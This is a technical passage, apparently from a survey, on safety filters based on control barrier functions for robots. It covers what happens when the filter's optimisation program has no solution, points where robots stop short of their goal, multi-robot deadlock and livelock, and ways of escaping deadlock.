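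‖u − u_nom‖² + λ max(0, Q + δ)

where δ is a safety margin. If some action has a predicted harm of −δ or less, a large λ pushes the network towards the closest such action. If none does, the second term is positive for every action, and a large λ favours the action with the least predicted harm.

The first term can still pull the result towards the nominal action, but the resulting increase in predicted harm is limited. Let D be the largest distance between two allowed actions. Choosing the least harmful action would make the first term at most D², so the chosen action's predicted harm can exceed the minimum by no more than D²/λ. For accelerations between −5 and 5, D² is 100, and a λ of 1,000 limits the excess to at most 0.1. This bound applies to an exact minimizer of the formula, but the network only approximates one, and the critic's predictions may be wrong.

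This approach is most useful when an accident is certain. A vehicle 2 metres from the wall at 5 metres per second will hit it whatever it does, but full braking cuts the impact speed to 2.2 metres per second. The designer has to define harm so that it decreases with impact speed, because if harm depended only on whether the vehicle touched the wall, braking would not reduce it.

*FAITH* tests the idea on a humanoid robot with 29 joints that must avoid touching a person. The robot regains its balance without contact after a light push, but after a strong one it gives up its balance and falls away from the person, although it received no reward for falling in a particular direction. A simpler simulation, similar to the vehicle at the wall, started from states where a violation was unavoidable. There, the method had the lowest average peak harm of those tested.

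Without a solver, infeasibility is harder to detect from the logs, because the network outputs an action at every step whether or not a safe one exists. The log has to include the critic's prediction, and even a positive value may be a prediction error.

### Pass-through

Pass-through executes the nominal action unchanged, so the policy is in full control when the filter can no longer find a safe action. For the vehicle at the wall, braking drops from 5 metres per second squared to zero in a single step. At 4.36 metres per second, the vehicle uses up its 45 centimetres of margin in about 0.1 seconds, after which a collision is unavoidable. The program does not become feasible again before the impact, because the required braking keeps rising as the gap shrinks. A policy that has always relied on the filter to brake may never have learned to brake on its own.

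No guarantee remains, but pass-through isn't always the worst choice. The car in the earlier example needed 10 metres to stop but only 6.3 metres to swerve around an obstacle. If its program fails 8 metres from the obstacle, full braking leads to an impact at about 4.5 metres per second. If the policy is already proposing the swerve, pass-through would let the car miss the obstacle. But pass-through executes whatever the policy proposes without checking it, even if the policy proposes driving straight on. Comparing the predicted harm of the swerve with that of braking would keep the benefit without trusting the policy blindly.

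None of the seven filters in this section uses pass-through as its fallback. Wu and colleagues use the phrase "passed through unchanged" for actions that the filter has certified as safe. Pass-through can also happen by accident, for example when a programmer stores the nominal action in the variable that goes to the motors and overwrites it only if the solver succeeds. Every solver failure then sends the nominal action to the machine. In a log of nominal and executed actions, such a step looks the same as one where the filter approved the action, and only the solver's status distinguishes the two.

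## Why a single robot can stop at a point that is not its goal

The robot in front of the finite wall stopped because its nominal velocity had no sideways component, even though its optimization program always had a solution. Few robots approach an obstacle exactly head-on, but some combinations of controller and obstacle lead robots from a wide area to a point where they stop. In control engineering, an undesired equilibrium, or stop for short, is a state other than the goal where the filtered system stands still.

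### The equilibrium condition

Mestres and colleagues consider a nominal controller that, without the filter, would bring the robot to its goal from every starting state. The nominal motion, N(x) = f(x) + g(x)u_nom(x), is the rate of change of the state under the nominal action.

Suppose a robot with a safety filter is at rest away from its goal. The nominal motion is zero only at the goal, so the filter must be changing the action. It makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition, so the barrier function h changes at a rate of exactly −αh. But h is constant while the robot is at rest, so αh is zero and the robot is on the boundary of the safe set.

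The correction is a multiple of g(x)ᵀ∇h(x). To hold the machine still, it has to cancel the nominal motion:

N(x) = −μ g(x)g(x)ᵀ∇h(x), with μ > 0 and h(x) = 0

Mestres and colleagues prove that every state satisfying these two conditions is one where the robot stops. For a velocity-controlled robot, the first condition becomes u_nom = −μ∇h, so the nominal velocity points straight into the obstacle. If it had a sideways component, the filter would leave that component unchanged and the robot would slide along the surface.

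With several obstacles, the same reasoning shows that a robot stopped away from its goal must be at the edge of at least one of them. In the inside corner between two walls, the filter cancels any nominal velocity that lies between the two directions pointing straight into the walls, so the robot can stop there even if its nominal velocity doesn't point straight into either wall.

### What moves a stop

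The barrier gain α does not appear in the equilibrium condition, because αh is zero on the boundary for every α. The gain only affects how quickly the robot settles against the boundary. The stopping point also stays the same under different barrier functions for the same safe set. For example, distance to the obstacle and squared distance (each minus its value at the margin) have gradients that differ only in length at the boundary, which changes only μ.

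A high-order CBF gives the same result. The filter then acts on ψ₁ = ḣ + α₁h, so ψ₁ must be zero where the robot stops. A robot at rest has ḣ = 0, so h must also be zero.

An engineer can move the point where the robot stops by changing the nominal controller, the safety margin or the objective. If the objective penalizes changes to one motor command more than changes to another, the correction no longer points along g(x)ᵀ∇h(x).

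### A stop that attracts robots

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, give an example with a velocity-controlled robot and one round obstacle. The goal is at (0, 0), and the obstacle is a circle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3), with distances here in metres. The controller tries to reduce

V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²)

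Reis and colleagues use a program with a relaxed CLF condition, but a plain filter with the nominal velocity −∇V = (−6x₁, −x₂) shows the same effect. At (0, 4.5), directly behind the obstacle, this velocity is (0, −4.5), which points straight into the obstacle, so the robot stops.

If the robot is moved a small distance ε sideways along the surface, the controller pulls it back towards the centre line at 6ε. But the surface slopes away from the top with slope ε/1.5, so the downward velocity of 4.5 pushes the robot outwards at 3ε. The robot therefore returns at 6ε − 3ε = 3ε, and its displacement shrinks as e^(−3t). In the original program, a common factor multiplies both velocities, so the rate is 3 times that factor.

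With V = ½(x₁² + x₂²), the controller steers straight at the goal. The pull back is only ε, while the outward push is still 3ε, so the displacement now grows as e^(2t) and the robot slides around the obstacle.

The same calculation works for any weight k on x₁² and any position on the surface. If θ is the angle from the top of the obstacle, measured at its centre, a robot pressed against the surface moves according to

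θ̇ = sin θ · (2 − (k − 1) cos θ)

| Weight k | Small sideways displacement | Part of the surface from which robots slide to the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grows at rate 2 | None |
| 2 | Grows at rate 1 | None |
| 4 | Shrinks at rate 1 | Within 48° of the top |
| 6 | Shrinks at rate 3 | Within 66° of the top |
| 11 | Shrinks at rate 8 | Within 78° of the top |

At k = 6, the formula gives two more stopping points, near (1.37, 3.6) and (−1.37, 3.6). A robot just above either one slides up to the top, and a robot just below it slides down and reaches the goal.

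A controller's convergence rates do not determine whether it will create an attracting stop. Mestres and colleagues prove that, for any two convergence rates, one controller with those rates has an attracting stop behind a round obstacle and another has only a stop that robots slide away from. In the example, swapping the two weights is enough to switch between these cases. With V = ½(x₁² + 6x₂²), the pull towards the centre line is ε and the outward push is 18ε, so the robot slides away.

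A controller that drives straight at the goal can also get stuck if the obstacle is wide. A wide ellipse with the same centre and 3-metre depth as the circle has a flatter top, so the outward push is weaker. If the ellipse is more than about 5.2 metres wide, the push is weaker than the pull of ε, and the stopping point attracts the robot. On a straight wall there is no outward push.

### The gain changes which robots get stuck

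In a plot by Reis and colleagues, a robot that starts at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, never reaches the goal. With the plain filter, whether a robot starting there fails to reach the goal depends on the gain, although the stopping point itself does not.

With α = 1, the filter intervenes at once because the robot is approaching the obstacle too fast for such a low gain. The filter slows the approach but leaves the motion around the obstacle unchanged. That motion brings the robot above the top of the obstacle before it gets close, and it settles at (0, 4.5). With α = 50, the filter doesn't act until the robot is within about 20 centimetres of the obstacle. By then the robot is at the side, more than 66° from the top, and it slides down towards the goal.

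A high gain does not help every robot. A robot that starts directly above the obstacle reaches the stopping point at any gain, and for robots with inertia a high gain can make the optimization program infeasible.

### A condition that is stricter than its proof

Reis and colleagues state a general test for an attracting stop in their preprint. At a stop, the gradients of V and h are parallel, so ∇V = c∇h for some number c. The theorem requires the matrix H_V − cH_h to be positive definite, where H_V and H_h contain the second derivatives of V and h.

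The paper's own example does not meet this requirement. With h = ½(distance² − 1.5²), where distance is measured from the obstacle's centre, c is 3 and the matrix has diagonal entries 6 − 3 = 3 and 1 − 3 = −2. Positive definiteness requires both entries to be positive, but the second is −2 for every weight k, so this stop could never meet the printed condition for being attracting.

The proof, however, uses only directions along the boundary, where the relevant number is 3. It handles motion towards or away from the obstacle separately, showing that the barrier gain shrinks such displacements. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (Reis and Aguiar, 2024) extends the result to machines with drift and to several separate obstacles. Its theorem tests only directions perpendicular to ∇h, and the paper describes the earlier result as a special case. The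 example is therefore correct, and the printed condition is stronger than the proof needs.

### Why noise helps with only one kind of stop

The stopping point at the top is a saddle when k = 1. A robot that comes straight down the centre line reaches it, but any sideways displacement grows. Mestres and colleagues point out that the starting positions that lead to a saddle in the plane form a set of measure zero, which means the set has no area. A robot that starts at a random position therefore has zero probability of ending up at the saddle.

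A very small disturbance is enough to free a robot from this saddle. If noise moves the robot 1 millimetre off the centre line, it reaches the side of the obstacle about 4 seconds later. In a noise-free simulation, a robot that starts exactly on the centre line would stay deadlocked permanently, but a real robot would soon escape.

At k = 6, the same one-millimetre displacement disappears within seconds. To escape along the surface, the robot has to move about 1.7 metres, past one of the two saddles, while the filtered motion carries it back at up to 1.8 metres per second. A steady sideways drift slower than that only shifts the point where the robot comes to rest. Random noise could free it, but only if the disturbances were large or happened to push the same way for long enough.

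### How many stops an obstacle creates

For motion in a plane around one bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues prove that the number of stops is always odd. If every stop is either a saddle or attracting, there is one more saddle than there are attracting stops. The round obstacle has one saddle when k = 1, and two saddles and one attracting stop when k = 6.

The proof uses the fact that trajectories in a plane cannot cross, so no trajectory can cross the path leading into a saddle. The l such paths divide the free space into l regions, each containing exactly one attracting point. One of these points is the goal, and the other l − 1 are points where the robot can stop without reaching it.

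If the safe set is bounded, like the floor of a closed room, the number of stopping points other than the goal is even, and half of them are saddles. The number can be zero, for instance when the safe set is a region {V ≤ constant} for a function V that the nominal controller always decreases, because the filter then never has to act.

But a robot can stop away from its goal even in a round, empty room. In one of Mestres and colleagues' examples, the room has a radius of about 3.16 and is centred at (0, 2), with the goal at (0, 0). The nominal controller is stable but takes a detour. At (3, 3), on the wall, its velocity is (9, 3), which points straight out of the room. Without the wall, the robot would leave the room and come back. With the filter, it stays at (3, 3), which is an attracting stop.

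Dents in obstacles trap a robot more easily than flat surfaces do, because their sloping sides guide it inwards. Mestres and colleagues show this for a velocity-controlled robot and a peanut-shaped obstacle. If the controller pulls the robot towards the goal separately along each axis, the stopping point in the dent attracts the robot however strong the two pulls are. In another example, the robot has a single motor input and the obstacle is shaped like a hook. There, an attracting stopping point exists for every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal. They do not rule out a nonlinear controller that avoids it.

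### Why at least one stop usually remains

Mestres and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Koditschek, which implies that no continuous controller can safely bring a robot to its goal from every starting position around a bounded obstacle. The robot passes the obstacle on the left from some starting positions behind it and on the right from others. Between these there must be positions from which a continuous controller takes the robot past on neither side. In the plane, the best possible outcome is therefore a single saddle point, provided the robot does not circle forever.

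Reis and Aguiar prove a more specific result for quadratic V and elliptical obstacles. For a robot that can move directly in every direction, at least one stop on the boundary always exists. In the round-obstacle example, the reason is easy to see. All points with ∇V = c∇h satisfy

6x₁ = c·x₁ and x₂ = c(x₂ − 3)

On the centre line, the second equation gives x₂ = 3c/(c − 1). When c is just above 1, this point is far above the obstacle. As c increases, it moves down towards the obstacle's centre, so it must cross the surface, which it does at c = 3. The two saddles come from c = 6, where the first equation holds for every x₁.

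Reis and Aguiar cannot remove every stop, so they look for a V that leaves only unstable stops, and call such a V compatible with the barrier. In the example, any k below 3 gives a compatible V. Reis and colleagues had earlier proposed rotating V while the robot moves, and proved that no stops remain on the boundary. Tan and Dimarogonas object that Reis and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the resulting program has a solution.

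### Programs that stop a robot in open space

The proof that a robot's stopping points lie on the boundary applies to a filter that corrects a nominal action. A program that combines a CBF with a relaxed CLF condition can also stop a robot far from any obstacle. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) derive the locations of these stops in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*.

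In one of their examples, the dynamics are ẋ = x + u, so the drift pushes the robot away from the goal, and V is half the squared distance to the goal. The program minimizes ½‖u‖² + ½λδ², where δ is the amount by which it relaxes the CLF condition. A larger action would bring the robot closer, but at some distance relaxing the condition adds less to the objective. The robot comes to rest √(2/λ) from the goal, which is 1.4 for λ = 1 and 0.1 for λ = 200. It can stop at any point at this distance. Robots that start closer to the goal move out to this distance and robots that start farther away move in to it, so only a robot that starts exactly at the goal stays there.

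A second example, whose state is a position and a velocity, also has a drift away from the goal. Robots stop 0.86 from the goal at λ = 10 and 2.7 from it at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, they drift to the edge of the safe set, at 7.

Tan and Dimarogonas remove these interior stops by choosing a nominal action that satisfies the CLF condition without relaxation and using the program only to compute a correction to it. The robot in the first example then reaches the goal exactly for any λ, but with a round obstacle of radius 2 centred at (0, 4), it can still stop at (0, 6). They prove that no value of λ removes this stop from the modified program.

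### Lines of stops and runaway motion

Stops can fill a continuous stretch as well as occur at isolated points. One example by Mestres and colleagues amounts to a vehicle on a track, with its goal at position 0 and a rule that forbids forward motion between positions −2 and −1. A vehicle standing anywhere on that stretch stays there. No controller could obey the rule and reach the goal from there, so the filter is not the cause.

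A safety constraint can also prevent a machine from staying in a bounded region. Suppose x₁ obeys ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂, the motor controls x₂ through ẋ₂ = u, and the safety constraint is x₂ ≥ −1. A controller could bring x₁ back to zero by making x₂ negative enough if there were no constraint, but with it, x₁ grows without limit if it starts above 1, even though the machine always satisfies the constraint. Mestres and colleagues prove that for every linear machine with fewer independent inputs than state variables, some flat safety boundary has this effect under any controller.

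If the boundary is bounded, as it is around a single obstacle, a high enough gain keeps every trajectory that starts in a given bounded region bounded. The proof assumes motors with unlimited output, so limits on the action may rule out a gain that high.

### Circling without a stop

A robot can also keep moving and never reach its goal if its motion settles into a limit cycle, a closed path that it repeats forever. Mestres and colleagues prove that, for motion in a plane, a high enough gain rules out limit cycles in the safe set. Every bounded trajectory then ends at the goal or at another point where the robot stops.

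In three dimensions, a limit cycle can exist at every gain. In their example, the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred 2 metres from the goal, and the nominal motion spirals around the line through the goal and the ball's centre. The limit cycle is a circle of radius 0.92 on the ball's surface, and one lap takes about 6.3 seconds. A cross-section through the ball has the same proportions as the round-obstacle example with k = 6, and the circle passes through the positions of that example's two saddles, so it repels nearby robots as they do. A real robot would leave the circle and either reach the goal or settle at the attracting stop behind the ball. The example therefore proves that limit cycles are possible, but not that robots would end up in one.

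Xue and Figueroa are more concerned with livelock along an obstacle, which does trap robots and which they call dysfunctional circulation. It occurs mainly near concave obstacles, and they warn that it can persist even after a relaxed CLF condition removes the stops on the boundary.

Suppose a robot is inside a U-shaped obstacle, its goal lies behind the closed end, and the controller moves it sideways whenever the filter blocks it. The robot follows the inner wall towards the opening, which takes it away from the goal. If the controller turns back to the goal as soon as the filter no longer blocks the robot, the robot returns to the closed end and starts again. To get out, it has to keep following the wall even when the direct way towards the goal looks free. Xue and Figueroa add a constraint that steers the robot along the surface to make it do this.

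## How several robots block one another

When the obstacle is another robot with its own filter, both robots may give way, so that neither gets through. Grover and colleagues use the term "system deadlock" for the case where every robot in a team is deadlocked, meaning that each robot's executed action is zero while its nominal action is nonzero.

### A balance of forces

Their robots set their own velocities and have no speed limit. The nominal velocity of robot i is nᵢ = kᵢ(gᵢ − pᵢ), where pᵢ is its position, gᵢ its goal and kᵢ its controller gain, so it points straight at the goal. For two robots whose centres are a distance d apart and must stay at least D apart, the barrier function is h = d² − D². The two robots share the barrier condition equally. If eᵢⱼ is the direction from robot i to robot j, robot i has to satisfy

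eᵢⱼ · uᵢ ≤ α(d² − D²)/(4d)

The left side is the speed at which robot i approaches robot j. The program finds the velocity closest to nᵢ that satisfies one such condition for each neighbour. The optimality conditions for a quadratic program give its solution as

uᵢ = nᵢ − Σⱼ λᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ, with every λᵢⱼ ≥ 0

The weight λᵢⱼ is zero unless robot i is approaching robot j at exactly the permitted speed. In deadlock uᵢ is zero, which leaves

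nᵢ = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

The nominal velocity is therefore a weighted sum of the directions towards the blocking neighbours. Grover and colleagues interpret this as a balance of forces, in which the goal attracts the robot and the neighbours repel it. A robot at rest has an approach speed of zero, which equals the permitted speed only if the distance d equals the required distance D. Every deadlocked robot is therefore at this distance from at least one neighbour, on the boundary of the safe set, as a single robot is when it stops at an obstacle.

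A single neighbour can block a robot only if the goal lies exactly in that neighbour's direction, but two neighbours can block it when the goal lies in any direction between them.

### Two robots head-on

Suppose two robots drive straight at each other, each towards a goal behind the other, with D = 1 metre and α = 1. The table gives the highest speed at which each robot may approach. The times assume that both robots propose speeds above this limit from the moment they are 2 metres apart.

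| Distance between centres (m) | Permitted speed of each robot (m/s) | Time since d = 2 m (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.208 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 0.048 | 2.7 |
| 1.01 | 0.005 | 5.0 |
| 1.001 | 0.0005 | 7.3 |

The permitted speed falls to zero as the gap between the robots shrinks to 1 metre. With a higher barrier gain, they reach that distance sooner but still stop there.

Grover and colleagues prove that this always happens if the starts and goals lie on one line, each goal is beyond the other robot's start, and the robots start far enough apart that neither filter acts at first. The result holds for any two positive controller gains. A higher gain does not let one robot push its way through, because it changes only the length of the nominal velocity. If one robot's nominal speed is 1 metre per second and the other's is half that, the filter starts to slow the faster robot at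 a distance of 4.2 metres and the slower one at 2.4 metres. Below 2.4 metres, both approach at the same speed. Unequal gains change where on the line the robots meet, but they give neither robot a sideways velocity.

The outcome does depend on exact alignment. If the line between two touching robots tilts by an angle θ, each filter removes only the velocity along that line, and the remaining sideways velocities turn the pair. When both controllers have gain k and the goals are a distance G apart, the tilt grows according to

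θ̇ = (kG/D) sin θ

With k = 1 per second, G = 4 metres and D = 1 metre, a sideways offset of 1 centimetre grows to a quarter turn in about 1.3 seconds. Small tilts also grow if the two gains differ. *Multiagent Systems With CBF-Based Controllers* (2023) treats such instability as a benefit because it helps robots avoid gridlock. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) credits that work with identifying the two-robot deadlock as an unstable saddle.

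In experiments with Khepera IV robots, which have two wheels and cannot drive sideways, Grover and colleagues found that two robots deadlocked only if their headings were perfectly aligned at the start. Sensor noise made this alignment hard to achieve, so the researchers tested their remedy by starting the robots in a deadlocked position.

### Three robots do not need perfect symmetry

In the three-robot theorem of Grover and colleagues, the robots start at the corners of an equilateral triangle. They have equal gains, and each robot's goal is straight across the centre. The triangle shrinks evenly until its sides have length D, and then the robots stop. The proof relies on this symmetry throughout.

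The force balance, however, allows deadlocks that are much less symmetrical. In a triangle with sides of length D, the directions from each robot to its two neighbours are 60° apart. The robot stays at rest if its goal lies anywhere between those directions, up to 30° to either side of the line through the centre.

Such a triangle also recovers from small displacements. As long as each robot's nominal velocity points well inside the 60° wedge, both of its conditions bind and together fix both components of its actual velocity, so the direction of the goal has no further influence. The gaps close, and the robots come to rest in nearly the same triangle. A whole region of starting positions therefore leads to deadlock, including many without symmetry.

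This may explain why three Khepera robots deadlocked in the laboratory when two would not. Grover and colleagues identify a second arrangement, a chain in which the middle robot touches both others but the outer two do not touch each other. They never saw this arrangement in simulations or experiments. Each outer robot in a chain has only one blocking neighbour, so it can move around that neighbour to reach a goal beyond it, as in the head-on case.

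In an earlier paper, *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems* (2019), Grover, Liu and Sycara prove that the set of two-robot deadlock states has measure zero, and conclude that random perturbations are one feasible way out. Measure zero alone does not justify this conclusion, since a single stopping point can attract robots from a wide area, as in the round-obstacle example. *Asynchronous Networks* (2017), a mathematical paper on systems whose parts can start and stop, distinguishes the deadlock states from the starting states that lead to them, and calls a deadlock "observable" if those starting states have nonzero measure. The triangle's deadlock states also have measure zero, because three distances must equal D exactly, but the starting states that lead to them have nonzero measure.

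### The number of possible deadlocks

Grover and colleagues represent a deadlock as a graph, with a point for each robot and a line between any two robots that are exactly D apart. Three robots have four possible graphs: one triangle and three chains that differ in which robot is in the middle. They report 18 graphs for four robots.

The figure of 18 equals the number of graphs in which each robot touches one or two others: 12 chains, 3 rings and 3 ways to form two separate pairs. But one robot can also touch three others, so the full number of arrangements is larger.

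For three or more robots, a lower bound on the number of deadlock arrangements is (N + 1)(N − 1)!/2, which counts only chains and rings. It is 15 for four robots, 72 for five and about 2 million for ten. These numbers do not measure how likely a deadlock is, because many of the arrangements are unstable and swapping two robots counts as a new arrangement. But the number grows so quickly that handling each arrangement separately soon becomes impractical.

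### Hard cases for the definition

Grover and colleagues' definition of deadlock has no minimum duration, so a robot that stops behind two others and continues when they drive away counts as deadlocked while it waits. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) instead defines a deadlock as occurring only if at least one robot that hasn't reached its goal has zero input for longer than a threshold, typically a few seconds. This excludes brief pauses, though a long wait at a busy crossing would still count.

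In the head-on example, the robots slow down but their executed velocity never reaches zero, so they meet the definition of deadlock only in the limit. Grover and colleagues' software therefore checks whether the executed velocity is below a small threshold. With a threshold of 1 millimetre per second, it would detect the deadlock 6.6 seconds after the robots were 2 metres apart. With α = 0.1, detection would take about 43 seconds, although the robots are just as stuck. A robot slowly squeezing through a gap could also fall below the threshold, so the software needs to check progress as well as speed.

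For robots that control their acceleration, a zero action can mean constant speed. If a robot is moving at 1 metre per second and the filter cancels its nominal acceleration, its executed action is zero and its nominal action is not, but it may still be moving toward its goal. The 2019 definition therefore also requires the robot's velocity to be zero.

Livelock does not meet the definition of deadlock because the robots keep moving. Grover and colleagues leave livelock out of their analysis because they saw no oscillation in their simulations. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) links both failures to the order in which robots pass through a contested area. In deadlock, all robots yield and progress stops, while in livelock they keep adjusting their motion without settling on a lasting order.

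A robot parked at its goal can block another robot without being deadlocked. Its nominal action is zero, so only the robot trying to get past meets the definition of deadlock. Grover and colleagues write that in a two-robot system either both robots are in deadlock or neither is, which overlooks this case. In open space, the moving robot gets around the parked one unless the parked robot is exactly on the line between it and its goal. In a narrow corridor, the moving robot waits forever because the parked robot's controller doesn't command it to move.

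If a robot stops because its program is infeasible, the log may show the same zero executed action and nonzero nominal action, but the robot may be in danger. Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, simulated two robots passing a stationary third from opposite directions. The middle robot's program became infeasible, and its fallback, braking, had no effect because the robot was already at rest. The other two robots had feasible programs, but these were built on the middle robot doing half the avoiding, and they hit it. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) had already distinguished deadlock, which it attributes to conflicting goals, from infeasibility caused by crowding. For Grover and colleagues' velocity-controlled robots, the program always has a solution if the robots start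 at least D apart, because each robot can stop instantly.

Rostomyan and colleagues define deadlock for a whole team of robots that follow fixed corridors through a shared conflict zone. The team is deadlocked when every robot has zero speed and zero input and none has cleared the zone. This definition suits a crossing where the main danger is that all the robots wait for one another. But if one of three robots gets through and the other two then block each other permanently, the state is not a deadlock under this definition. Ruling out deadlock in this sense therefore guarantees that some robot can move, but not that every robot will arrive.

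### How often random starts end in deadlock

Jankovic and Santillo measured how often robots get stuck when they have no method for resolving deadlocks. They simulated five acceleration-controlled robots, each with a radius of 2 units, in a circular area with a radius of 11 units, so the robots covered about a sixth of the area. They tested every policy on the same 100 random sets of starts and goals, and each run lasted 100 seconds. They report that every run that had not finished by then was gridlocked.

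The centralized policy solves one program for the whole team, using every robot's nominal action. Under the follower policy, each robot takes full responsibility for avoiding the others, and under the reciprocal policy it takes half. With CCS2, each robot assumes that the others' nominal accelerations are zero, computes actions for the whole team, and executes only its own. PCCA is similar but corrects its predictions by observing what the others do.

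| Policy | Runs stuck | Runs with an infeasible program | Slowest successful run (s) | Runs stuck with a wider safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Follower | 3 | 27 | 67 | 11 |
| Reciprocal | 4 | 32 | 85 | 5 |
| CCS2 | 4 | 0 | 31 | 5 |
| PCCA | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

The four stuck runs under CCS2 are the clearest cases of deadlock, because its program never became infeasible. With the follower and reciprocal policies, some robots may have stopped because a program had no solution, in which case the solver returned the action with the smallest violation. Jankovic and Santillo do not say how many of the stuck runs this affected.

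The cut-off time also affects which runs count as stuck. Under the reciprocal policy, one team took 85 seconds to finish, so its run would have counted as stuck with a 60-second limit.

Four stuck runs to none could be due to chance, but 11 to none is very unlikely to be. The wider margins came from a second set of trials, in which Jankovic and Santillo increased each policy's required distance to make up for its worst violation in the first set. The follower policy had the largest violation, so it got the widest margin. Wider margins leave less room to pass, which probably explains why more of the follower's runs got stuck.

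The locked triangle suggests why a centralized program helps. When each robot has its own filter, each has to stop approaching its neighbours on its own. A single program only has to keep the distances between robots from shrinking too fast, so it can rotate the whole triangle. If each robot's goal is straight across the centre, a slight rotation brings every robot closer to its goal, and the rotation continues. Sinhmar and colleagues likewise write that deadlock equilibria remain stable under purely local policies. For velocity-controlled robots, this is true of the triangle but not of the head-on pair, which is unstable even with separate filters.

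### How much symmetry matters in practice

A head-on deadlock between two robots in open space depends on symmetry, so it is unlikely on real hardware. In two hardware trials by Sinhmar and colleagues, six wheeled robots crossed a circle to opposite sides, and each robot's starting position differed by 0.8 to 2.5 centimetres between the trials. The robot that passed first in one trial passed last in the other. The controller is designed to amplify small differences, so the result does not show what a CBF filter would do, but errors of this size are enough to break up a head-on deadlock.

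Sinhmar and colleagues also ran centralized and decentralized CBF-QPs on 50 random scenarios for each of five team sizes, from 4 to 32 car-like robots. Every robot reached its goal safely under their own controller, but a smaller share did under either CBF-QP. Because this measure does not separate deadlocks from collisions, it does not provide a second estimate of the deadlock rate.

With more robots or less space, deadlock can occur from ordinary starting positions. None of Jankovic and Santillo's random starts was exactly symmetric, yet robots got stuck in 3 to 4 percent of runs under the three policies where this happened at all, and in up to 11 percent with wider margins. These rates are for five robots in a fairly crowded area and would probably be lower with more space.

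Walls can have the same effect as a third robot. If a corridor is too narrow for two robots to pass at the required distance, robots heading in opposite directions will block each other when they meet inside it, however they are aligned. The walls prevent the sideways motion that would otherwise free them, so at least one robot has to back out. A nominal velocity that always points at the goal is never in the direction needed to do this.

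## Methods for escaping or preventing deadlock

When a filter has stopped a robot short of its goal, solving the same program again gives the same answer. To get the robot moving, engineers can change the nominal action, add constraints to the program, or change how several robots share the work of avoiding one another. (They can also train a learned policy to stay out of conflicts, which changes the policy rather than the filter.)

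### Acting before the filter or after it

Suppose two velocity-controlled robots are deadlocked at the required minimum distance of 1 metre, and the software adds a random velocity of 0.1 metres per second to free them. If it adds this velocity to the nominal action, the filter removes any part that would bring the robots closer. The safety guarantee covers any nominal action, even a random one, because the set of safe actions depends on the state, not the nominal action. If the software adds the velocity to the filter's output instead, half of all directions bring the robot closer to the other, and at this distance any approach violates the constraint.

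A sudden change in the nominal action can make the executed action jump, although the safety theorem assumes a continuous controller. Occasional jumps do not compromise safety, because h never falls faster than αh before or after them. The optimization program must still have a solution wherever the robot goes next.

The order also matters when a detector raises a false alarm. A robot that is only waiting for others to pass also triggers a threshold on executed speed, like the one Grover and colleagues use. The false alarm causes a short detour if the response goes through the filter, but it can cause a collision if the response bypasses the filter.

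### Random perturbations and a sideways bias

Randomly perturbing the nominal action frees a robot from a saddle, where any small sideways displacement grows. This works for two robots that meet head-on in open space, but it is much less effective for three robots deadlocked in a triangle. Each of the three stays at rest as long as its nominal velocity points within 30° of the triangle's centre. If the nominal velocity is 1 metre per second towards the centre, the filter completely cancels any sideways perturbation below 0.58 metres per second. A larger perturbation moves the robots, but they can settle back into nearly the same triangle when it ends. Grover and colleagues reject this method because it does not rule out the deadlock recurring.

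A consistent sideways bias works better. If every robot in the triangle turns its nominal velocity 45° to the right, the filter leaves each one moving at 0.26 metres per second, mostly around the centre and partly away from it, so the triangle rotates and widens. A bias of 20° would have no effect.

Robots can turn to escape a deadlock without exchanging messages, but they must all turn right or all turn left. Suppose two robots meet head-on with their goals 4 metres apart, and one turns 45° right while the other turns 45° left. Both drift sideways in the same direction, still face to face. After 2.5 metres, the pull toward their goals cancels the effect of the turn and they stop again. While they drift, a detector based on speed would wrongly report that the deadlock is over.

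### Moving the reference when a robot is stuck

Xie, Zhan and Chin (2026), in *FORMULA*, change the nominal action only when a detector reports a deadlock. Their robots follow a leader in formation. Each robot plans its actions towards a reference state, which it computes from the states of its neighbours and the leader, and a learned CBF then filters the planned action. The deadlock indicator is

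E = sign(|J − L| + |v|) − sign(J)

where J is the cost of the planned actions, L measures violations of the CBF conditions and v is the robot's speed. The sign function is 1 for a positive number and 0 for zero. Xie and colleagues want a negative E to mark a robot that barely moves because safety penalties dominate. As printed, however, E is negative only if the speed is exactly zero and J exactly equals L, which would almost never happen in a simulation. A working version needs tolerances for both.

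When E is negative, the robot replaces its reference x_ref with x + T(x_ref − x), where the matrix T changes the direction or distance of the reference from the robot. If T is a quarter turn, for example, a reference 2 metres ahead becomes one 2 metres to the side. The robot switches back to the original reference as soon as E is no longer negative. This may lead it back to where it got stuck, and it could then move back and forth indefinitely, turning the deadlock into a livelock. Keeping the new reference until the robot has made measurable progress would reduce this risk.

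The new reference passes through the filter, so it does not weaken the filter. But the filter often failed to keep the required distances. The team kept them at 86 percent of time steps with two followers and 72 percent with eight. A hand-written CBF kept them at 72 and 48 percent, respectively. Each figure comes from a single run. The rates may be low because the filter treats the action as a velocity, while the robots in the model take accelerations and turning rates.

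The only deadlock test is a simulated crossing with four robots, all of which got through. Xie and colleagues give no success rate over repeated runs. The method also assumes that neighbours exchange their states without delay over a fixed network.

### Rotating the Lyapunov function

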